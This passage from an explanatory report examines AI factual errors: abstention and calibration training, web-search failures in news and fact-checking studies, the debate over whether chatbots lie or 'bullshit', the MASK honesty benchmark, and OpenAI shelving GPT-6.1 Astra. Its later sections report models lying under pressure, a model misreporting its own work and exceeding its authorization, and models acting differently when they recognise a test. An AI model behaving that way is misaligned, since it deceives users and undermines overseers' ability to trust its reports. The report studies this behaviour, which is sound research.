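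They ran four variants of this training three times each and found no consistent gain. This is only limited evidence against the idea, because each run used just 504 questions and one small computer. But the result agrees with their point that, although the reward gives the model a reason to decline when its chance of being right is below t, it can't provide an estimate of that chance.

They had better results with a separate selector. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy of it on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, so that it learned to estimate whether an answer was correct. The software showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. They compared this with a filter that used the original model's own estimate, testing both on new questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. The filter let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those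 answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Per 100 questions, the selector let through about 26 right answers and the filter about 16, and each let through 4 or 5 wrong ones.

The improvement only partly carried over to a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where the selector beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains. Users ask assistants far more varied questions than either set contains, so a selector that needs retraining for each kind of question would have limited use.

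A different kind of reward makes the model state a confidence q with each answer and penalizes the squared distance from the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

which is smallest when q equals p. For a guess with a 10% chance, claiming 10% costs 0.09 on average and claiming 90% costs 0.73. In theory the model does best by being honest about its doubt.

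A model's stated confidence can settle into a narrow range. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two sets of mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. The success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Further fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, spread the confidence out again and made it follow accuracy more closely. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods that train accuracy and calibration together could not fix overconfidence without making models noticeably worse at solving the problems.

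### What an abstention costs

A user who asks ten questions and gets four refusals may well switch to an assistant that always answers, even if more of its answers are wrong. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep refusals rare, regardless of leaderboards. How many refusals users would tolerate surely depends on what they are asking and how easily they can check the answer.

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld about 9 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 32 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.28 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on its own uncertainty, the threshold is about 0.62. Most people would accept either trade for a question about a drug dose, but someone trying to remember a film title they would recognize on sight might prefer a guess.

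A model may also say "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly when it received only the question, and 46% when the prompt also told it to make its best guess. It had apparently been declining about 9% of the questions even though it could have answered them correctly. Some of the extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but a model can rarely name an obscure award winner by luck. If Calderon and colleagues are right that leading models have stored most of the facts they miss, teaching a model to recall better would sometimes help more than teaching it to decline.

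A three-way choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out much of what a careful person would say. An assistant could give the season of Kalai's birthday, offer a guess and call it one, or ask which PGGB the user means. Kalai and colleagues accept that their scheme is crude in this way. Their example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th," shows that stating exact probabilities would not be much better in conversation.

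The hardest objection concerns the threshold, because some errors do much more harm than others. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, and a figure that is too high is much worse than one that is too low. Zong and colleagues use the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a legal claim and is told "a year". A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably say that, but one who has only watched legal dramas on television should not.

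Users almost never tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model could therefore learn to obey confidence thresholds in tests and still guess in ordinary conversations. Its developer has to choose a default threshold for those conversations. OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1.

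## Why does searching the web not cure the problem?

An assistant that is unsure of a fact can look it up instead of guessing or declining. This works very well for questions with one fixed answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with thinking and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. Without browsing, the same model got about 40% of the questions wrong. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably faulty, so there is almost no room left for improvement.

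SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change and asks only for single, short facts. Search is less reliable when the web holds both an old answer and a new one, or when a reply makes many claims and needs a source for each. It also can't help if the model doesn't search, which is a particular risk with outdated facts.

### Facts that change after training

A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. The model's parameters don't update as the world changes, so its stored knowledge is at best current to that date.

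Nothing marks a stored fact as out of date. People writing in 2025 called Keir Starmer the prime minister without knowing when he would leave office. The company's standing instructions may include today's date, but the model still has to infer that the office could have changed hands. Models can also easily miss changes from shortly before the cutoff, because people keep writing about a change for years after it happens. If a model's training text ended a month after the asylum support rate rose from £8.86 to £9.95, it probably contained the old figure far more often than the new one.

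The signals of doubt described earlier do little to reveal outdated facts. A model tends to give a different date each time it invents a birthday, but it repeats an outdated fact nearly every time and assigns it a high probability. The name is also familiar, so a feature for unknown names would not activate. A model can be well calibrated on everything up to its cutoff and still be confidently wrong about later events.

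A better guide is how quickly facts of that kind change. Suppose the holders of an office serve three years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. The probability that a stored name is out of date t years after the cutoff is then

1 − e^(−t/3)

which is about 15% after six months and 28% after a year. A benefit rate that changes every April is certain to be out of date once an April has passed, while the capital of France carries almost no risk. An assistant that followed this rule would look up the prime minister every time, however sure it was of the name.

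### How each step of a search can fail

A search has six steps: deciding to search, wording the query, choosing pages, reading them, composing the answer and citing the sources. If each step went right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all six would go right only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). This is a rough illustration, because assistants can sometimes recover by searching again, and a correct answer can have a bad citation.

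*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, contains many real examples from assistants' answers to news questions. In late May 2025, journalists asked assistants who the pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each sometimes named Francis, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Gemini gave no link and suggested checking the website of the Dutch broadcaster NOS, so it probably answered from stored knowledge. When asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini answered that such a widely known fact needed no recent NOS article. That is a reasonable ground for not searching about EU membership, but the same reasoning would lead an assistant not to check the pope's name, which was also widely known and had recently changed.

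A model may also skip a search because a subject looks familiar. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about real but obscure ones. If familiarity affects the decision to search in the same way, a model will be least likely to search for subjects it has only partly learned.

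The model writes its search query using what it has stored, so a mistake there can affect what the search returns. A search for "Keir Starmer prime minister policies" will mostly return pages about Starmer, whereas "who is the UK prime minister" would probably expose the mistake. A narrow query can also miss relevant pages. The journalists had told the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible. Perplexity answered that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. Perplexity also found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the site, he had not made one.

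Search engines return good and bad pages together, and the assistant has to choose between them. Copilot told one user that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, relying on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini and Perplexity both used satire as a source for factual claims. In a trial that Full Fact reported in August 2026, a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

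Reliable web pages may be scarce just after an event. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Bangla Mirror's *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders* (2026), thinks chatbots probably rely on social media then. They can also rely on state media. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company Forum AI found that chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers on foreign policy.

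An assistant can find an accurate page and still give an answer that doesn't match it. In May 2025, Gemini wrote about Donald Trump's second term as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. It seems to have relied on its stored knowledge instead of the page. In another answer, it said US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the page it cited, the tariffs were meant to punish the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

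A model may combine inconsistent passages in its answer. In one reply, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and said that he had died on 21 April. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates, which is especially misleading when a death toll is still rising. A model can also make up plausible information when some is missing. When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist.

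The citation can also be wrong. ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle for its claim about Pope Francis. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations", because they give an impression of research without supporting the claim. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini also produced links to pages that did not exist.

Forum AI reported that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, even though readers may take a long list of sources as a sign of accuracy. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the result needs independent confirmation. The result is plausible, though, because an answer with many citations usually makes many claims, any of which could be wrong.

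### Full Fact's daily questions

From mid-July 2026, Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. A single day's test would not have shown that some answers were right on one day and wrong on another.

In its account of the study, TRT Haber doesn't say whether search was on for all five chatbots. Search must have been available for at least some answers, because on 4 August Gemini used a count of small-boat arrivals up to 1 August, which could not plausibly have been in any model's training text. DeepSeek's outdated answer about the prime minister may still have come from stored knowledge, so the outdated answers can't all be counted as search failures.

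The error in Gemini's small-boats answer is easier to diagnose. Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from that total of 14,526 to get 12,210 for January to June. But the total also included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer was too high by the number who arrived that day. The search had found recent figures, and Gemini copied and subtracted them correctly, so a user who checked the subtraction would have found nothing wrong. Most of the chatbots' answers to this question were right, and an assistant could have avoided the calculation by quoting an official half-year figure.

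The old asylum support rate that Gemini and Claude sometimes gave shows a different weakness. It had been out of date for about thirteen months when the study began. The error could have come from training text that ended before June 2025. It could also have come from a search, because old guidance and news stories stay online after a rate changes and rarely carry a warning that they are out of date.

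Several models presented a rule that applied in only one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. A search could easily lead to this error, since a page written for readers in England may not mention Scotland.

Full Fact nevertheless called the overall results mixed. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The charity's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was that the models gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. He urged companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

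Full Fact's earlier trial used harder material. From February 2026, its reporters asked several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about false claims just before publishing fact checks on them, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so we can't calculate an error rate.

The repeat questions showed that search can correct one error in an answer without preventing others. Grok's first answer included the false claim that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact check appeared, its answer dropped that claim but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor. That error may well have come from outdated information, since he took office only in January 2026.

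OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to a model. Google said the charity had tested old Gemini models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them there. An app may search the web more readily than a model does through an API, or may give the model extra instructions. If so, API tests would overstate the errors that ordinary users see.

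### News and election answers

The EBU and BBC study avoided that objection by using the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked them the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, how well they separated fact from opinion, and whether the assistant added its own opinions.

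They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a significant problem of accuracy in 20%. The most common fault was sourcing, at 31%, which includes claims that the cited page doesn't support, missing sources and sources that can't be checked. An answer could therefore be entirely true and still count as having a significant problem.

Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Most of the difference came from sourcing. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited information to a source in a way that was false or impossible to verify, often with a phrase such as "according to" and a broadcaster's name. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been imitating a citation in response to the instruction to use the broadcaster's material. Ordinary users seldom give such an instruction,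 so the fault may be less common in everyday use.

Assistants had fewer problems with simple questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant faults in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The World Cup question has a fixed answer that many pages repeat, while the death toll had changed repeatedly and old totals were still online.

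The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. If we treat the answers as independent, the first fall is too large to be chance, but the second could be. The rounds also differed in their questions and in some of the products tested, with a paid version of ChatGPT in the first round and the free one in the second.

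Search may also have made assistants less likely to decline to answer. The EBU study recorded 17 refusals among 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. It cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In NewsGuard's tests, the non-response rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025 as chatbots adopted web search. An assistant with search results in its input always has something to write about, even if none of the results answers the question.

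More recent tests have found lower error rates, but they used different questions and grading. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and search tools. In October 2026, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. For questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate.

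On these voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four must have done so about 7% of the time on average. When asked about an election in Michigan, Claude gave online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used an API. The researchers said they had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on its website and found similar results. This answers the objection better than Full Fact could for its earlier trial, although the comparison was internal.

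### Real sources for unsupported claims

HalluHard tests whether assistants can support detailed claims with sources. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model generates two follow-up user questions, so each conversation has three turns. The prompts require the assistant to cite sources for its factual claims.

In the first three subjects, a grading program samples five claims from each reply, retrieves the cited sources, and checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. This definition is stricter than the one used so far, because a true claim fails if its cited source doesn't support it. For programming questions, the grading program checks the whole reply for software packages and functions that don't exist.

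The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or of replies for programming. The average weights the four subjects equally.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
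| GPT-5.2 with thinking, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate, but the benefit depended on the subject. It greatly reduced failures in research and medicine but did not help Opus 4.5 with programming or GPT-5.2 with law. The exact percentages depend on the grading program, which agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

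One failed claim was that SimpleQA includes questions on "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was to a real paper, by Wei and colleagues, and its details were correct, but the paper's criteria exclude questions whose answers change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper exists would have accepted the citation.

Failures of this kind are harder to eliminate than invented references. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how many claims had a bad reference and how many lacked support from their source. Together with the overall rates, these figures divide the claims into three groups, in percent:

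| Model | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references for both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 still cited real sources that didn't support its claims about as often as it did without search. Opus 4.5 did better, though more than a fifth of its claims still had this problem.

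The difference comes from how much of a source a model has to read. A paper's title and authors appear in search results and on many other pages, so a single search can show that the paper exists. The details of its methods and results often appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model could therefore cite the right paper but have to guess its contents.

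Opus 4.5 probably improved more because of the sources it chose. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic pages significantly more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia article is a less direct source than the original paper, but the model can read it without opening a PDF. Tools that open PDFs should reduce this problem, so the results are weak evidence about assistants that already have them.

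Errors can also persist after a search. In the subjects that required citations, failures became more common as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later. The model's input includes the whole conversation, so an earlier mistake can affect later answers. A user who doubts a reference may get a better answer by asking about it in a new conversation.

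## Is a confidently wrong answer a lie?

A confidently wrong answer is usually not a lie. A liar says something they believe is false, and a wrong date or figure rarely gives any sign that the model did this. But language models can do something much closer to lying. Under pressure, they have contradicted answers they give consistently to neutral questions, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had misreported its own work in internal tests. Testers find such behaviour by comparing a model's statement with its other answers or with a record of what it did, but neither comparison is possible with only a single wrong answer to a factual question.

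### Error, bluff, indifference and deception

Suppose someone asks four people for Adam Kalai's birthday and they all answer "3 July". The first has mixed him up with a colleague and believes the date, which is an error. The second has no idea but picks a date in the hope of being right, which is a bluff. The third is only making conversation and is indifferent to whether the date is right. The fourth knows the birthday is in autumn but wants the questioner to miss the party, which is deception.

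Bluffing differs from indifference to the truth, though the two are easy to confuse. A bluffer, like a student guessing in an exam, gains only if the guess is right, and so cares whether it is true. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests put models in this situation by rewarding guesses.

A bluff can also come close to deception. The prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 for a date only if the model knew it, so the reply "3 July" implied that it did. Even if the model had no view about the date, it might have represented this implied claim as false.

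### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar at least pays attention to the truth.

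Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do.

Their argument for soft bullshit covers two cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is meant to produce text that resembles human writing. They conclude that in both cases ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its output is true. They acknowledge that a rock has no intention to convey truths either. But unlike a rock, ChatGPT produces what look like assertions, and its design makes them convincing.

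"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Developers refined ChatGPT through a process similar to selective breeding, and as a result it comes across as a normal conversational partner. If coming across this way is a function that counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is.

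Hicks and colleagues also reject the word "hallucination", because it suggests that the system has misperceived the world. In their view, the same process produces true and false sentences, so ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. If the theory applies equally to "Paris" and "3 July", a wrong answer is hardly evidence for it, and a fall in the error rate from 31% to 5% would not count against it. Their argument therefore has to rest on how the systems work.

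Fisher thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right but needs revising. If indifference is a state of mind, a mindless machine can't have it. Even if it is only the absence of an attitude, Frankfurt was writing about speakers, and wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says because it hasn't said anything. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a model bullshits if it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a claim without first assessing whether the claim is true.

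By this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, including photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. She suspected that ChatGPT had begun checking its output, though two replies to the same prompt could also differ by chance.

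The "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku check only whether a name is familiar. A model with such a check has assessed whether it is likely to have an answer, but Fisher's definition requires more than that.

Andrew Routledge rejects the charge that chatbots bullshit, arguing in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that it has implausible implications. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025) gives a short version of his case. Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and without one the concept loses its moral force. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. Routledge holds that chatbots have no ulterior motive.

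He adds that a model can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the one that makes the sentence true. This is a good reply for facts that thousands of pages repeat, but it is much weaker for Kalai's birthday, where the training text may contain nothing to steer the model towards the right date and the model can still give a wrong one.

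Other versions of the charge focus on post-training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures whether an answer is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure indifference to truth. It reports that this kind of training is associated with greater indifference and with more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

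Truth does have some influence on the reward. A rater who recognizes a false answer can mark it down, and developers train models on problems with checkable answers. But a rater who can't tell whether a birthday is right may well prefer a definite date to an admission of ignorance. Indifference to truth is therefore probably greatest for obscure facts, which models are also most likely to lack.

### What would show deception

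A good case for deception needs evidence that the model represents an answer as false, gives that answer anyway, and does so more often when the false answer brings a benefit, such as a higher score in training or success at the task in the prompt.

Sensitivity to gain is not enough to show that an agent is lying, because an agent can also gain by bluffing. It does help to rule out malfunctions. If a fault garbled an agent's reports at random, some mistakes would make its work look worse than it was. If each mistake independently had a 50% chance of flattering the agent, the chance that ten in a row would all flatter it is 1 in 1,024. Even then, training might have made flattering phrases more likely without the agent representing them as false, so testers also need evidence that it represents them as false.

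The birthday guess fails the first test. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, with no sign that it had stored the real birthday and was hiding it, and none of the dates served any purpose better than the others. The low probability the model gives each date means only that the date rarely comes up. A person who picked a date at random would know it was almost certainly wrong, but it would take further evidence to show that the model represents its chosen date as false.

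A wrong answer comes closer to a lie when the model has stored the right one. When Gemma 2 named BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, it contained information that favoured the right answer. But Gekhman and colleagues had to train a probe to extract that information, and naming BMW served no obvious purpose, so the model more likely failed to recall the answer than lied.

Calderon and colleagues found that leading models recalled many more facts when they could think first, which offers another test of this explanation. Thinking should help a model that has trouble retrieving a fact, but it wouldn't obviously lead a model to reveal a fact it was hiding, since the model's incentives haven't changed.

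A model that claims to have done work it did not do is harder to excuse. Suppose an assistant answers a question about a benefit rate without searching the web, then says it checked the official website. Unlike Kalai's birthday, whether the model searched can be determined from the conversation in its input. It may still have copied a phrase that often appears in careful answers. Testers could ask it neutrally whether it had searched. If it said no, but claimed to have searched whenever the task required it, deception would become a much better explanation.

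A model's false account of how it reached an answer is weaker evidence of lying. If a model adds two numbers without writing out any steps, its later explanation that it "carried the one" may only repeat how people explain addition.

### MASK: contradicting an answer under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of comparison to test 30 models. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, including 500 kept private to detect models tuned to the public ones. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%).

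The model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which honesty conflicts with another goal. It might, for instance, have to write a press statement for an organization that would benefit from a different figure. Testers also ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, MASK treats them as the model's belief. A second language model then identifies what each reply claims. With S for the claim under pressure, B for the belief and T for the truth,

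lie: S ≠ B

inaccuracy: B ≠ T

A model that writes 9% for a poverty rate that was actually 11.4% is inaccurate but honest if it believes its answer, and lying if it believes the correct figure. MASK does not count a lie if the model evades the question or gives inconsistent answers to the neutral questions used to establish its belief.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask the model to invent statistics, write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Others put it in a situation that favours denying a well-known fact, give it private facts and encourage it to misrepresent them to the user, or test whether it sticks to a falsehood it has already told.

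MASK uses neutral factual questions only to establish what a model believes. A wrong answer to one of them can lower the accuracy score but can't by itself count as a lie. By MASK's rules, DeepSeek-V3 would have no belief about Kalai's birthday, because it gave three different dates.

The same model did lie in 53.5% of the examples on MASK. Among the ten models whose rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often, at 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, at 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples, because many replies were evasive or concerned facts on which the model had no consistent belief.

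Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but to lie in more of the examples.

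The way MASK calculates honesty may partly explain that second result. Larger models give consistent answers more often, so they have more beliefs to contradict. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs in 50 of 100 examples and lies in 25 of those, while a large model has them in 90 and lies in 36. The large model lies more often overall, but less often when it has a belief (40% of the time rather than 50%). It is safer to conclude that greater scale did not make models honest. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning.

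The MASK Benchmark also tested whether its method was detecting lies. After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, the researchers asked it, outside its assigned role, whether its statement was true. Its self-reports agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. In a separate check of 150 examples, human labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. These results suggest that the model could usually identify its false statements afterwards, but they are weaker evidence that it represented the statements as false while writing them.

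A sceptic could reply that the models were only doing what the prompt wanted, like a ghostwriter who drafts a dishonest press release. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the examples and did not test for it separately. The objection matters if we are asking whether a model has deceptive aims of its own. It matters little to a reader who believes the press release. A ghostwriter who knows the figures are false also shares the blame.

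Adding an instruction to be honest helped only somewhat, raising the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the lie rates it found may not apply to assistants in late 2026.

### Tests of newer models and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In its system cards for o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI measured hallucination by checking answers against known facts. Tests of a model's conduct need different evidence. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. The card also covers cases in which the model reasons in its working text about how it will be graded or rewarded. This matters for honesty tests because a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added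 a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. In one test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorized target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. This test measures whether a model stays within its limits, so a model could pass it and still give a false account of its work or get many birthdays wrong.

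On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in staying within its authorization and in how it "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

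Testers can detect this kind of falsehood by comparing the model's report with a log of its actions. This comparison doesn't measure factual recall, and a model could recall facts well but misreport its work, or the reverse.

However, there is little public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story did not name either evaluation, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the model internally represented its reports as false or had lost track of a long task.

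Training may have given GPT-6.1 Astra a motive to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. If training rewarded completed work and the grader could not always check it, a false claim of completion would sometimes have earned the reward, though nobody has shown that this happened. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. OpenAI will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, which suggests that it expects to correct the problem in post-training.

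### Doubt that does not reach the answer

The hardest cases to judge are wrong answers that a model states confidently even though an internal signal indicates doubt. Whether such an answer is deceptive depends on what that signal does.

A probe can detect a pattern that the rest of the network doesn't use when it produces the reply. In that case, it would be wrong to call the answer a lie on the basis of what the probe found.

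The signal may also be too weak to change the reply. In the open models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the parts that favoured declining were often too weak to reverse an earlier push towards answering. This resembles a bluff, since the model has some indication that it should decline but answers anyway. But it doesn't show that the model was trying to hide its doubt.

To conceal its doubt, the model would have to admit it only when doing so had no disadvantage. Researchers could test for this by asking the same question several times and changing only what the model gains from a confident answer. If the internal signal of doubt stayed equally strong but the model stopped admitting doubt when it had more to gain, it would be misrepresenting its confidence for gain.

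Whether a guess presented as an answer is misleading also depends on the instructions. In an exam that rewards guesses, everyone understands that an answer may be a guess, so an unqualified answer misleads nobody. The prompt about Kalai's birthday ruled out guesses, so giving one without saying so is much more misleading.

DeepSeek-V3 guessed when the prompt told it not to, and its tone didn't indicate whether it knew the fact. We can't tell from its answers whether it had an internal signal of doubt or what effect such a signal had. To establish that it intended to mislead, researchers would have to examine its internal state or test how its answers changed with its incentives.

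## Do simple mistakes show that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous?

Simple factual mistakes are weak evidence about how dangerous an AI system could be, because models that still invent facts also solve research-level mathematics problems and finish difficult programming tasks. Sceptics have a better argument when they point to reliability, since a small chance of error at each step makes failure much more likely over a long task. Agents, which are programs that let a model act over many steps, have become much more accurate since 2024 but only slightly more reliable. Nobody knows whether unreliability will hold them back for years or only until someone finds a remedy.

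### The argument from weakness

Inconsistency is stronger evidence than ignorance that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous, since many highly capable people don't know Adam Kalai's birthday either. When Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death, it failed to apply the common knowledge that dead people don't hold office. A system with a dependable world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they change, would have rejected that answer.

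In *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus refers to his 2020 argument that the limits of statistical models call for world models and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more broadly against the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. They cite a 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. In their view, neither high scores on individual, often well-known tasks nor correct solutions to open problems in mathematics establish that ability.

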